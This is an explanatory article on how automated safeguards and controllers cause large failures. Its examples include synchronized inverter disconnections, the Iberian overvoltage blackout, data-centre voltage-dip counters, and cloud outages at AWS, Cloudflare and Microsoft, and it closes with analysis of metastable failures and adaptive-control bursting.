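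The fuel savings may be much smaller on ordinary roads than on the track, where the waves brought cars almost to a halt on every lap. *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (Wang, 2025) reports that, in a simulated line of ten vehicles, automated control cut oscillations by up to 47% but fuel use by no more than 3%.

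## Protection settings that disconnect many devices from the grid at once

Devices on a power grid all measure the same frequency, and those in one region measure similar changes in voltage. If many have the same setting, they can all respond to a disturbance within a second. In a line of cars with adaptive cruise control, by contrast, a disturbance takes time to travel because each car reacts to the one in front.

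The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When they produce too little, their spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its nominal 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe or 60 in North America; the frequency rises when they produce too much. Voltage differs from place to place, and operators have to keep it within limits everywhere because equipment can fail when the voltage is too high or too low. Operators also hold reserves to cover the largest sudden loss they plan for.

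Many devices protect themselves by disconnecting from the grid when its frequency or voltage leaves a set range. One household's solar panels disconnecting has a negligible effect, but if a million households' panels disconnect together while producing 5 kilowatts each, the grid loses 5,000 megawatts (MW), the output of about five large power stations.

### Germany's 50.2 hertz problem

Solar panels feed the grid through an inverter, which converts their direct current into alternating current and contains the controller. Inverters in Germany used to switch off when the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. A high frequency means supply exceeds demand, so removing some supply is the right response. The setting did no harm while solar power was rare.

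The grid frequency in Germany reached 50.2 hertz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006, according to NS Energy. The European grid could cope with a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. Once Germany had built enough solar capacity, a similar disturbance on a sunny day could have disconnected more than four times that amount. In *Grid-related ancillary services*, the German economy ministry (BMWi) compared the capacity at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power stations.

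Suppose a surplus of 1,000 MW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz while 12,000 MW of solar power is running. If every inverter is set to disconnect at 50.2 hertz, all 12,000 MW switches off and the surplus becomes a shortage of 11,000 MW. If the inverters are instead divided into twelve equal groups with different thresholds, starting at 50.2 hertz, the first group to disconnect removes the surplus and the other eleven stay on. The thresholds differ by only a fraction of a hertz, so each inverter has nearly the same protection in both cases.

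German engineers found this problem by analysis, before it caused a blackout. The *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, a forum of the electrical engineers' association VDE, estimated that changing the solar systems would cost 65 to 175 million euros. An ordinance that came into force in July 2012 required local grid operators to carry out the work and solar system owners to cooperate. Owners could keep inverters that could not meet the newest rules, as long as those inverters met a less demanding setting.

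By August 2014, installers had changed the setting on about half of some 400,000 systems, pv magazine (2014) reported. They were supposed to finish 90,000 medium-sized systems by May, but the work required grid operators, owners, installers and inverter makers to coordinate. By comparison, Waymo, which owned all its cars, updated its fleet in twelve days. Systems of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt, which presumably left the old setting in place on many household roofs.

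The larger old systems now switch off at different frequencies, according to pv Europe, and newer inverters reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. The ministry also described a "49.5 hertz problem", in which generators switch off when the frequency is low. Even one generator switching off then worsens the existing shortage of supply.

### A misread frequency in California

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in southern California caused 15 short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protection equipment cleared each one normally. At 11:45 a.m., one of these short circuits led to the loss of 1,178 MW of solar output, although it had not cut the power lines to any solar plant. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the grid, traced the loss to the plants' own inverters in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar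 Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

About 700 MW of the loss came from inverters that miscalculated the frequency. Their manufacturers had set them to disconnect within 10 milliseconds, less than one cycle, if the frequency was 57 hertz or lower. The fault distorted the voltage wave for a few hundredths of a second, and the inverters calculated a falsely low frequency from the distorted wave. The grid's real frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz, even after the solar output was lost.

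A very small distortion can cause such an error. At 60 hertz the voltage crosses zero every 8.33 milliseconds. If an inverter calculates the frequency from the time between two successive crossings, and the distortion delays the second by 0.45 milliseconds, the result is 56.9 hertz, just below the threshold. If the inverter measured over ten full cycles instead, the same delay would give 59.8 hertz, and the inverter would stay connected.

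The threshold came from a misunderstanding of a table in one of NERC's standards, which listed instantaneous disconnection at 57 hertz. NERC meant that a plant was allowed to disconnect at that frequency to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers believed that it had to. Their inverters disconnected together because the manufacturers had all read the same table.

Roughly another 450 MW came from inverters that stayed connected but stopped supplying current because the voltage was too low. NERC's term for this is momentary cessation. The voltage recovered almost immediately, but these inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. A further 100 MW or so disconnected because of excess current inside the inverters, for reasons their makers had not yet established. (The three figures are approximate and add up to slightly more than the total.)

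Once the local utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they found eleven such losses between August 2016 and May 2017. The manufacturers recommended delaying an inverter's response to a low frequency long enough for the distortion to pass. NERC recommended that paused inverters resume within five seconds, and considered rewording the standard to make clear that disconnection was optional.

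Another fire led to a large loss of generation in October 2017, described in NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018). WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* lists four more large losses in 2024, the largest of 1,046 MW, all after faults that protection equipment had cleared correctly. An inverter has many protection settings, and correcting the one that caused the last event leaves the others unchanged.

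### Data centres that count voltage dips

In Northern Virginia, the grid lost demand instead of supply. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Many line faults are brief, so an automatic controller switches the line back on to check whether the fault has cleared. In this case, it tried three times from each end of the line. Each failed attempt caused another voltage dip, and NERC's *Incident Review* reports six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

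Data centres have batteries or flywheels that take over when the grid voltage dips, and many sites return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some also count the dips, and typically, after three in one minute, the controller moves the whole site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, called this the "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. It makes sense for a single site, because repeated dips suggest that more may follow and the batteries are designed to carry the load only for short periods.

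NERC's timings show how the two controllers interacted:

| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, but the voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it.

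This was a latent interaction, in which the line controller and the counters both worked correctly. No minute would have contained three dips if the second pair of attempts had come just over a minute after the first, as the third pair did after the second. Spacing the attempts this way might keep the line out of service for longer after a brief fault. NERC advised grid operators to consider sensitive customers when they set the timing of these attempts.

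A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that a mechanical failure put another 230-kilovolt line out of service and that data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to disconnect. Total demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net drop of nearly 4%. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes.

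From the owners' point of view, nothing had gone wrong at any of these sites. Power Magazine says the industry was slow to treat the trouble on the grid as a problem because it does not appear as one in a data centre's own event log. Manufacturers of adaptive cruise control similarly lack an incentive to prevent traffic jams, since the jams form behind the customer's car.

### The Iberian blackout

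The second group of data centres in Virginia disconnected because the first group's disconnection had raised the voltage, but the process stopped there. In Spain, on 28 April 2025, a similar feedback loop continued until the whole grid collapsed. More than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, describes it as the first blackout caused by overvoltage.

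Voltage on a grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines supply reactive power, so the voltage tends to rise when less power flows.

Spain's large conventional power stations had to adjust their reactive power to help control the voltage. Wind and solar plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in a constant ratio to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant absorbs about 20 units of reactive power for every 100 units of useful power. If it halves its output, it also halves its absorption and the voltage rises, whereas a plant that controlled voltage would respond to the rise by absorbing more. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical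 System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, notes that a royal decree of 2014 required the fixed ratio.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth between parts of the European grid. To stop these oscillations, operators in Spain and France reduced the flow across the border and switched lines back on. This worked, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Operators had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

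The rest happened in less than 90 seconds. The table combines timings from ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output; smaller ones reduce it or disconnect | About 700 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on overvoltage | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
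| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |

The large plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in the first minute. If their power factor was 0.98, they also absorbed about 100 megavars less reactive power. Each later disconnection further reduced the reactive power being absorbed, which raised the voltage and pushed more plants past their limits.

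Spain's 400-kilovolt grid could operate close to the voltage at which generators were allowed to disconnect. Its limit was 435 kilovolts at times, whereas Portugal's was 420, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Many had protection settings that did not match the requirements, and some disconnected at too low a voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The danger in Germany had come from a single shared setting, whereas the Spanish plants had various settings that were close together and a shared rule that meant each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

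Data from inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose. Grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of these systems.

The emergency plans worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, to bring demand back down to supply. The collapse began with too much voltage, and the power shortage that the plans address came only later. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further, because the lines then carry less power.

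### What is still in dispute

Most of the plants that disconnected in the blackout were renewable, and they caused trouble because of how the rules and settings had them respond to voltage. Inverters can control voltage, as spinning generators can. Early arguments about the blackout concerned renewable energy and inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's finding that Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with Europe even with much higher inertia.

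The dispute is now mostly about who was responsible for the weak voltage control. ENTSO-E found that several conventional power stations had not delivered the expected reactive power and faced no economic penalty for this. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for another study by the research institute EPRI, *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which gives more attention to the grid operator. The review notes that fewer voltage-controlling power stations were scheduled that day than on any other day in 2025, and that operators had made more than a hundred manual switching actions during the morning. EPRI states that it does not assign blame.

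These accounts are compatible. The engineer Bialek (2026) lists both the power stations' poor compliance and the fact that only ten were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. ENTSO-E's simulations suggest that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Either more power stations or a better response from those already running would have increased that margin. How much each shortfall contributed remains unresolved, and the answer matters a great deal to the companies that may have to pay.

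The rules are also disputed. ENTSO-E concluded that they need to adapt. Spain's regulator, the CNMC (2026), also proposed improvements, but maintained that the rules and tools for guaranteeing supply already existed. Solar industry groups reply that the law did not let renewable plants help control voltage.

In April 2026, the CNMC (2026) opened sanction proceedings for suspected breaches of the rules, some of them on days other than that of the blackout. It stressed that the proceedings do not in themselves attribute the blackout to the companies involved. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the regulator had calculated the first penalties, for minor breaches. The cases the regulator classes as very serious include ones against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company. It expects to close about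 fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### Timers that save money and create a new peak

Devices can also act at the same time because they save money in the same way. Many electricity companies offer lower rates at night, so a timer that starts charging a car when the lower rate begins cuts the owner's bill. If every owner on a street uses one, all the cars start charging at once.

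In this invented example, 1,000 households each have a car that needs 10 kilowatt-hours a night, which takes about 86 minutes on a 7-kilowatt charger. Each household uses another 1.5 kilowatts in the evening and 0.5 kilowatts overnight. Electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 10 cents from midnight to 7 a.m.

| When charging starts | Cars charging at once | Highest total demand | Cost per car |
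|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, spread over 5–11 p.m. | About 240 | 3,200 kW | $3 |
| At midnight | 1,000 | 7,500 kW | $1 |
| At a random time between midnight and 5 a.m. | About 290 | 2,500 kW | $1 |

The midnight timer saves each household $2 a night but more than doubles peak demand on the local grid. A random start saves just as much and brings the peak below its original level. Households have no reason to prefer it, however, so the charger's manufacturer or the electricity company has to make it the default.

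Smart thermostats can cause the same problem. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, 2022) found that default schedules that turn up the heating before people wake can make many homes heat at the same time and raise the morning peak. Each home still saves energy because its heating runs less overnight. As more homes replace gas boilers with electric heating, more of that peak falls on the grid.

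### New rules for staying connected

"Ride-through" rules require a device to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Staying connected slightly increases the risk to the device but reduces the risk to the grid, so owners seldom have a reason to do so on their own. In 2019, PJM and its members agreed on voluntary ride-through guidelines for wind and solar plants. In July 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approved a binding ride-through standard for large inverter-based plants.

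pv Europe reports that Spain changed its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025, six weeks after the blackout, so that renewable plants could help control voltage. Full implementation was to take several more months. ENTSO-E's panel wants plants to stop using a fixed power factor wherever possible, grid operators to switch shunt reactors automatically, and Spain to keep its grid within Europe's common range of 380 to 420 kilovolts.

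The panel recommends that small solar systems stay connected during brief periods of high voltage and that grid operators check generators' protection settings. These recommendations are voluntary. Germany's parliament passed a reform in January 2025 that requires local grid operators to check regularly that they can control solar systems, according to Clean Energy Wire.

Rules for data centres are at an earlier stage. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation* describes the recommendations on large loads that NERC issued in 2025, asking grid companies to respond by 28 January 2026. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest disconnection in Virginia, FERC ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads and submit the first of them by 31 December. These first standards will not include ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. David Souder, a PJM executive,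 argues that such requirements must be in place before a data centre connects.

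## Cloud outages caused by automation meant to keep services running

In Virginia, voltage-dip counters that protected data centres disturbed the grid. Automation inside data centres can also disrupt the services it is meant to protect. Cloud providers rent out computing services over the internet, such as databases, storage and processing time. They run so many servers that some are always failing, so they rely on programs to redirect traffic, replace servers and retry failed requests. In several recent outages, programs like these started the failure, spread it or delayed the recovery.

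### An empty address record at Amazon

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the failure to the automation that maintained the database's internet addresses.

Programs find a service through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB's addresses belong to load balancers, which distribute incoming requests, and AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for them. A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for dividing traffic among them. A second program, the DNS Enactor, applies the plan to each service address in turn. Three copies of the Enactor run independently in separate zones,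 so updates continue if one copy fails.

That night, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers in this timeline are invented, but the order of events is AWS's.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan at the main address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use, then starts | | 99 |
| 2 | Retries blocked updates at several other addresses | | 99 |
| 3 | Is still working through the list | Checks plan 110 and applies it to every address | 110 |
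| 4 | Reaches the main address and applies plan 100 | Starts cleaning up old plans | 100 |
| 5 | | Deletes plan 100 because it is many generations old | None |

Deleting the plan removed every address for the database's main name. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each program followed its rules. The slow Enactor checked its plan once, at the start, which is enough when the job finishes quickly. Retrying made sense because the plan had to reach every address. Deleting very old plans is also sensible if no Enactor is still applying one. The rules conflicted only because another Enactor overtook the slow one, whose plan was by then old enough to delete. AWS calls this a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order.

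Running three Enactors protected the service if one stopped, but it also allowed a slow Enactor to undo another's work, which could not have happened with only one. Checking the plan again immediately before each update would have removed most of the time in which this could happen. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. AWS mentioned no recent change to the automation in its summary, so an unusual delay seems to have been enough to trigger the conflict.

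### Why the recovery took all day

Engineers restored the address records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The main address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the DNS records |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the programs that manage EC2's servers |
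| 5:28 a.m. | Every server is under management again |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 recovers fully |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last of the main services recover |

EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual servers. Its management programs hold a lease on each physical server and need the DynamoDB database to confirm it every few minutes. During the DynamoDB outage, leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running kept working, but EC2 could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

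When the database came back, the management programs tried to renew the leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before the programs could complete them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. If the programs could process 1,000 attempts a minute and each attempt expired after ten minutes, they could clear 5,000 expired leases in five minutes. With 50,000, most attempts would expire before their turn and rejoin the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this situation, and its engineers eventually emptied the queues by restarting the programs selectively.

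The backlog then moved to the program that sends network settings to new virtual servers. Servers started without working connections, and an automatic health check alternately failed and passed them. Each failure took capacity out of service. The extra checking also overloaded the health-check system, which triggered failovers that removed more capacity, much of it healthy. The connection errors stopped when engineers switched off automatic failover. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove through failover.

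AWS's support site switched to another region as designed, but it locked out legitimate customers because a program holding account data returned invalid data. The site could bypass that program only if the program failed to respond.

### Failures that outlast their cause

EC2's lease problems continued for three hours after the database had recovered. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues named this kind of failure "metastable" in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems. A trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Bronson and colleagues found that the root cause is often a feature that makes the system more efficient or more reliable.

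Retries are the usual example. The file server described earlier could fail this way because its clients resent unanswered requests. The request rates below come from slides by Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, except for the recovery in the last two rows. In this example, a user's program waits two seconds for an answer and then tries once more.

| Stage | Capacity (requests per second) | New requests | Requests including retries | Result |
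|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | Prompt answers |
| Trigger | 600 | 700 | Up to 1,400 | The queue grows and answers come too late |
| Trigger gone | 1,000 | 700 | 1,400 | Still overloaded |
| Engineers turn away 300 new requests per second | 1,000 | 400 | 800 | The queue shrinks |
| Engineers let everyone back in | 1,000 | 700 | 700 | Prompt answers |

In the third row, the servers have all their capacity back but use much of it on requests that users' programs have stopped waiting for. Waiting does not help, so the engineers have to turn users away for a while, even though the servers could easily serve all of them if the programs did not retry.

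A short dip in capacity causes no timeouts if it ends before the wait reaches two seconds. At a capacity of 600 requests a second, the queue grows by 100 requests a second, so it takes 12 seconds to reach 1,200 requests, which is a two-second wait. If capacity falls to 300, the wait reaches two seconds after only 1.5 seconds.

The system in the example always recovers by itself if new requests stay below a certain level:

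safe level = capacity ÷ (1 + retries per request)

The safe level is 500 requests a second with one retry and 250 with three. Between the safe level and full capacity, the system works normally, but a trigger can tip it into lasting overload. Companies deliberately operate in this vulnerable range because staying below it would leave much of their hardware idle. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache (a fast store of recent answers) that handles 90% of requests lets the service accept 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle.

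Huang and colleagues reviewed hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are, and added a case from inside Twitter. They found 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including at least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages of the previous decade. Retries sustained more than half of the public cases. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or undetected bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load. Engineers responded by turning away or limiting work in more than 55% of cases. The reports were often incomplete, and the researchers marked some cases as only plausible.

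Brooker (2021) welcomed Bronson and colleagues' paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since control engineers and people in health care and operations research already knew such problems well. Operators cannot tell from the general pattern alone how close a particular service is to this kind of failure. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, propose estimating this by combining queueing models, simulations and emulated services.

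### Cloudflare's bot protection

Cloudflare's network carries traffic to its customers' websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 it had its worst outage since 2019, which Cloudflare (2025) traced to a change in database permissions. The change was meant to improve security and reliability by running queries under individual users' accounts, with finer limits on what each could do.

One query on that database produced a file for Cloudflare's bot protection, which uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The file lists the request features that the model uses. After the change, the query had access to a second set of tables with the same columns. Whoever wrote the query had assumed that only one set would ever be accessible and had not specified which to read, so the file now contained duplicates.

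The traffic-handling software accepted at most 200 features, a limit that kept memory use under control. When the file exceeded the limit, the newer version of the software crashed and returned errors to visitors. The older version stayed up but gave every request the score of a bot, which shut people out of sites that blocked bots. (Cloudflare's figures don't quite fit together. It normally used about 60 features, so the file must have grown more than threefold to pass 200, but the company describes it as having doubled.)

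An automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first errors, but Cloudflare's engineers took about two more hours to focus on the file. The database was being updated gradually, so every five minutes the query produced either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database it ran on, and the network kept recovering and failing. This looked like an attack, and Cloudflare's separately hosted status page happened to go down at the same time.

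Cloudflare released the database change in stages, but this did not contain the damage because each new file went quickly to the whole network. The company had a good reason to send files out quickly, since attackers change their methods quickly. Traffic largely recovered after engineers restored an old file at 14:30 UTC. Ten minutes later, waiting users and their repeated login attempts began to overload the customer dashboard, which took another 50 minutes to recover after engineers increased its capacity. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches to turn features off across the network.

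### Hochstein's conjecture

The software engineer Lorin Hochstein suggested in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017) that most major incidents in systems above a certain level of reliability involve either a manual intervention meant to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour of a subsystem whose main purpose is to improve reliability.

He gave three examples from AWS. In 2017, an engineer's attempt to debug a slow billing system led to an outage of the S3 storage service. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service under a protocol presumably meant to tolerate faults. In 2012, a program that monitored the health of other servers leaked memory.

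AWS's 2025 outage fits this category fairly well, since the race condition was between redundant copies of a program that moved traffic away from failed equipment. Cloudflare's outage is a less clear case, because bot protection is a security feature and the permissions change was routine work rather than a response to an incident. It counts only if "reliability" includes protection of any kind, or if the 200-feature limit counts as a subsystem.

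That flexibility makes the conjecture hard to test. Almost every large service has retries, health checks and failover, and some of them will play a part in almost any large outage. If playing a part is enough, the conjecture is nearly always true but uninformative. A stricter version would require the safeguard or intervention to have started the outage or turned a small one into a large one. An outage caused by a programming error or a shortage of servers, and not made worse by any safeguard, would then count against it. Because Hochstein wrote "most", refuting him would take many such cases. Anyone counting them would also have to decide beforehand which systems are reliable enough to include. Otherwise, they could dismiss any counterexample as coming from an unreliable system.

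Selection bias could explain much of the pattern. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers. If a server fails and its replacement takes over, the public never hears about it. The faults that become public are mostly those that the safeguards failed to stop, so the safeguards would naturally feature in the reports.

Suppose a service has 1,000 hardware faults a year, each of which would stop it for ten minutes. Automatic failover prevents all of these outages but causes a ten-hour outage every two years. Every major incident now involves the failover system, as Hochstein predicts, yet failover has cut average downtime from 10,000 minutes a year to 300.

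The conjecture may help predict where the next major outage will start without being an argument against safeguards. In *Failure As a Means to Build Resilient Software Systems*, an interview with Hochstein, Stiefel makes the more modest point that extra reliability can bring complexity, and complexity can bring new failures. A better test of the conjecture would compare major and minor incidents in the same system. If the pattern is more than a selection effect, safeguards should start a larger share of the major incidents than of the minor ones. Cloud companies have the records to check this, but the public summaries leave out the minor incidents.

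### Microsoft's outage in November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage that began on 12 November 2026 is a newer case to compare with the conjecture. It kept many customers from their email for almost 24 hours, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft traced it to a July update, made to fix an earlier problem, that introduced a defect in the gateway servers, which connect users to the email system.

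The defect caused lock contention, in which several processes need the same resource and queue up while one of them uses it. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft's preliminary report as saying that the update spread worldwide over several weeks and then ran for more than three months "without impact". The company had tested it under load, but only on older and weaker machines. Lock contention can be worse on a machine with more processor cores, because it runs more processes at once and more of them compete for the lock. A program that copes on a weak machine can therefore fail on a stronger one, although this is unusual. Bloomberg's *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, also said the simulated traffic in the company's labs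 did not match live conditions.

Three conditions then coincided. Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had a separate problem and automatically moved its traffic to the email gateway. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, and it was the busiest time of day in North America. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, but the final report, by Microsoft (2026), attributes it to planned maintenance. The final report also says the servers could normally have handled all three conditions together.

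Losing 14% of the servers raises the load on the others by about 16%. As servers stopped responding, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, which then encountered the same defect. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If users kept trying, each remaining server would have at least five times its normal load.

Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers again as soon as engineers brought them back, as in the retry example. Undoing the latest change, the usual remedy, didn't help because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour.

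The outage fits Hochstein's conjecture even on the stricter reading. A software bug caused the defect, but two safeguards, the transfer of Teams traffic and the rerouting between servers, turned it into a global failure.

### Is hurried patching to blame?

Microsoft's outage was one of several that month. A network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on 13 November. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and Apple and the National Security Agency had outages on the 17th. AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies have to install far more patches, and some specialists suspect that these patches are a common cause of the outages, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

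*AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that makes this case. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed that month, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, of the company A Security, said that firms often install emergency patches in critical systems without extensive testing. More patches would cause more outages even if engineers tested each one as carefully as before. However, one update can fix many flaws, so the number of updates has probably risen by much less than a factor of 20.

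The best direct evidence is a remark by Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence. He said that patching after an alert about flaws in the programming language PHP had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports his remark and notes that AI had helped to find the flaws. According to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* (2026), the NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance", and Clayton spoke of "routine upgrades" in Congress. These accounts could both be true if the agency installed the patches during planned maintenance, but then it is less clear that anyone rushed the patches.

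The other outages offer little support. Microsoft released its July update gradually and said that AI did not cause its outage, though Grantham-Philips and colleagues point out that the company has not explained what the original fix was for. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. Neither has linked its problem to a security patch. Clayton told Congress that there was no indication the events were related. They could still share an indirect cause, such as overworked engineers, even if no outage triggered another.

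A cluster of outages in one week is weak evidence of a trend, because people start to notice and connect failures they would otherwise have ignored. Better evidence would compare the number of outages that followed security patches with the number of patches installed, before and after AI began finding flaws in bulk. None of these accounts includes that comparison. For now, hurried patching is a plausible explanation of the NSA's outage, but there is no support for extending it to the others. Slower patching is also risky, since attackers had exploited more than 1,300 of the 100,000 flaws published in 2026, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Kitson. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, called JPMorgan's outage an "isolated incident" but still plans to investigate it thoroughly.

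## Controllers that tune themselves or learn from a reward

In the cases so far, engineers changed a controller or put it into new surroundings, but a program can also change a controller. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, which helps when engineers know little about the process being controlled or when that process changes over time. A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts it to raise a score. Either way, a program makes many small targeted changes that each improve some number, and no engineer reviews them one by one.

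### Bursting in adaptive control

Many adaptive controllers contain a simple model of the process they control. They compare the model's predictions with measurements, adjust the model to reduce the error, and choose each action as if the model were correct. Such a controller can run smoothly for a long time, break into large oscillations for no visible reason, and then settle down again, a behaviour control engineers call bursting.

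Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reproduces it with a process that has one output, which the controller should keep at a target such as 1:

real process: next output = 1.5 × output + *d* + control action

controller's model: next output = *θ* × output + control action

The controller estimates *θ* but has no term for *d*, a constant push from outside. It sets the action to 1 − *θ* × output, which would hit the target exactly if the model were right. The real output then follows this rule:

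next output = (1.5 − *θ*) × output + *d* + 1

The controller can make up for the missing term by overestimating *θ*. When the output is steady at 1, the process adds 1.5 + *d* at every step, and a model with *θ* = 1.5 + *d* predicts this exactly. In one of Åström's examples, *d* is 0.9 and the estimate settles at 2.4, which is wrong but harmless. When *d* is 1.1, the estimate drifts towards 2.6. The table shows how the system would behave if the drift stopped at various points.

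| Estimate *θ* | Multiplier (1.5 − *θ*) | Resting value of the output | Size of a 0.1 disturbance after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (correct) | 0 | 2.10 | 0 |
| 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.40 | 0.0001 |
| 2.3 | −0.8 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| 2.6 | −1.1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

The resting value gets closer to the target with each row of the table, so anyone watching the output would think the controller was improving. But disturbances also take longer to die out. Once the estimate passes 2.5, they grow, and the output swings further and further above and below its resting value.

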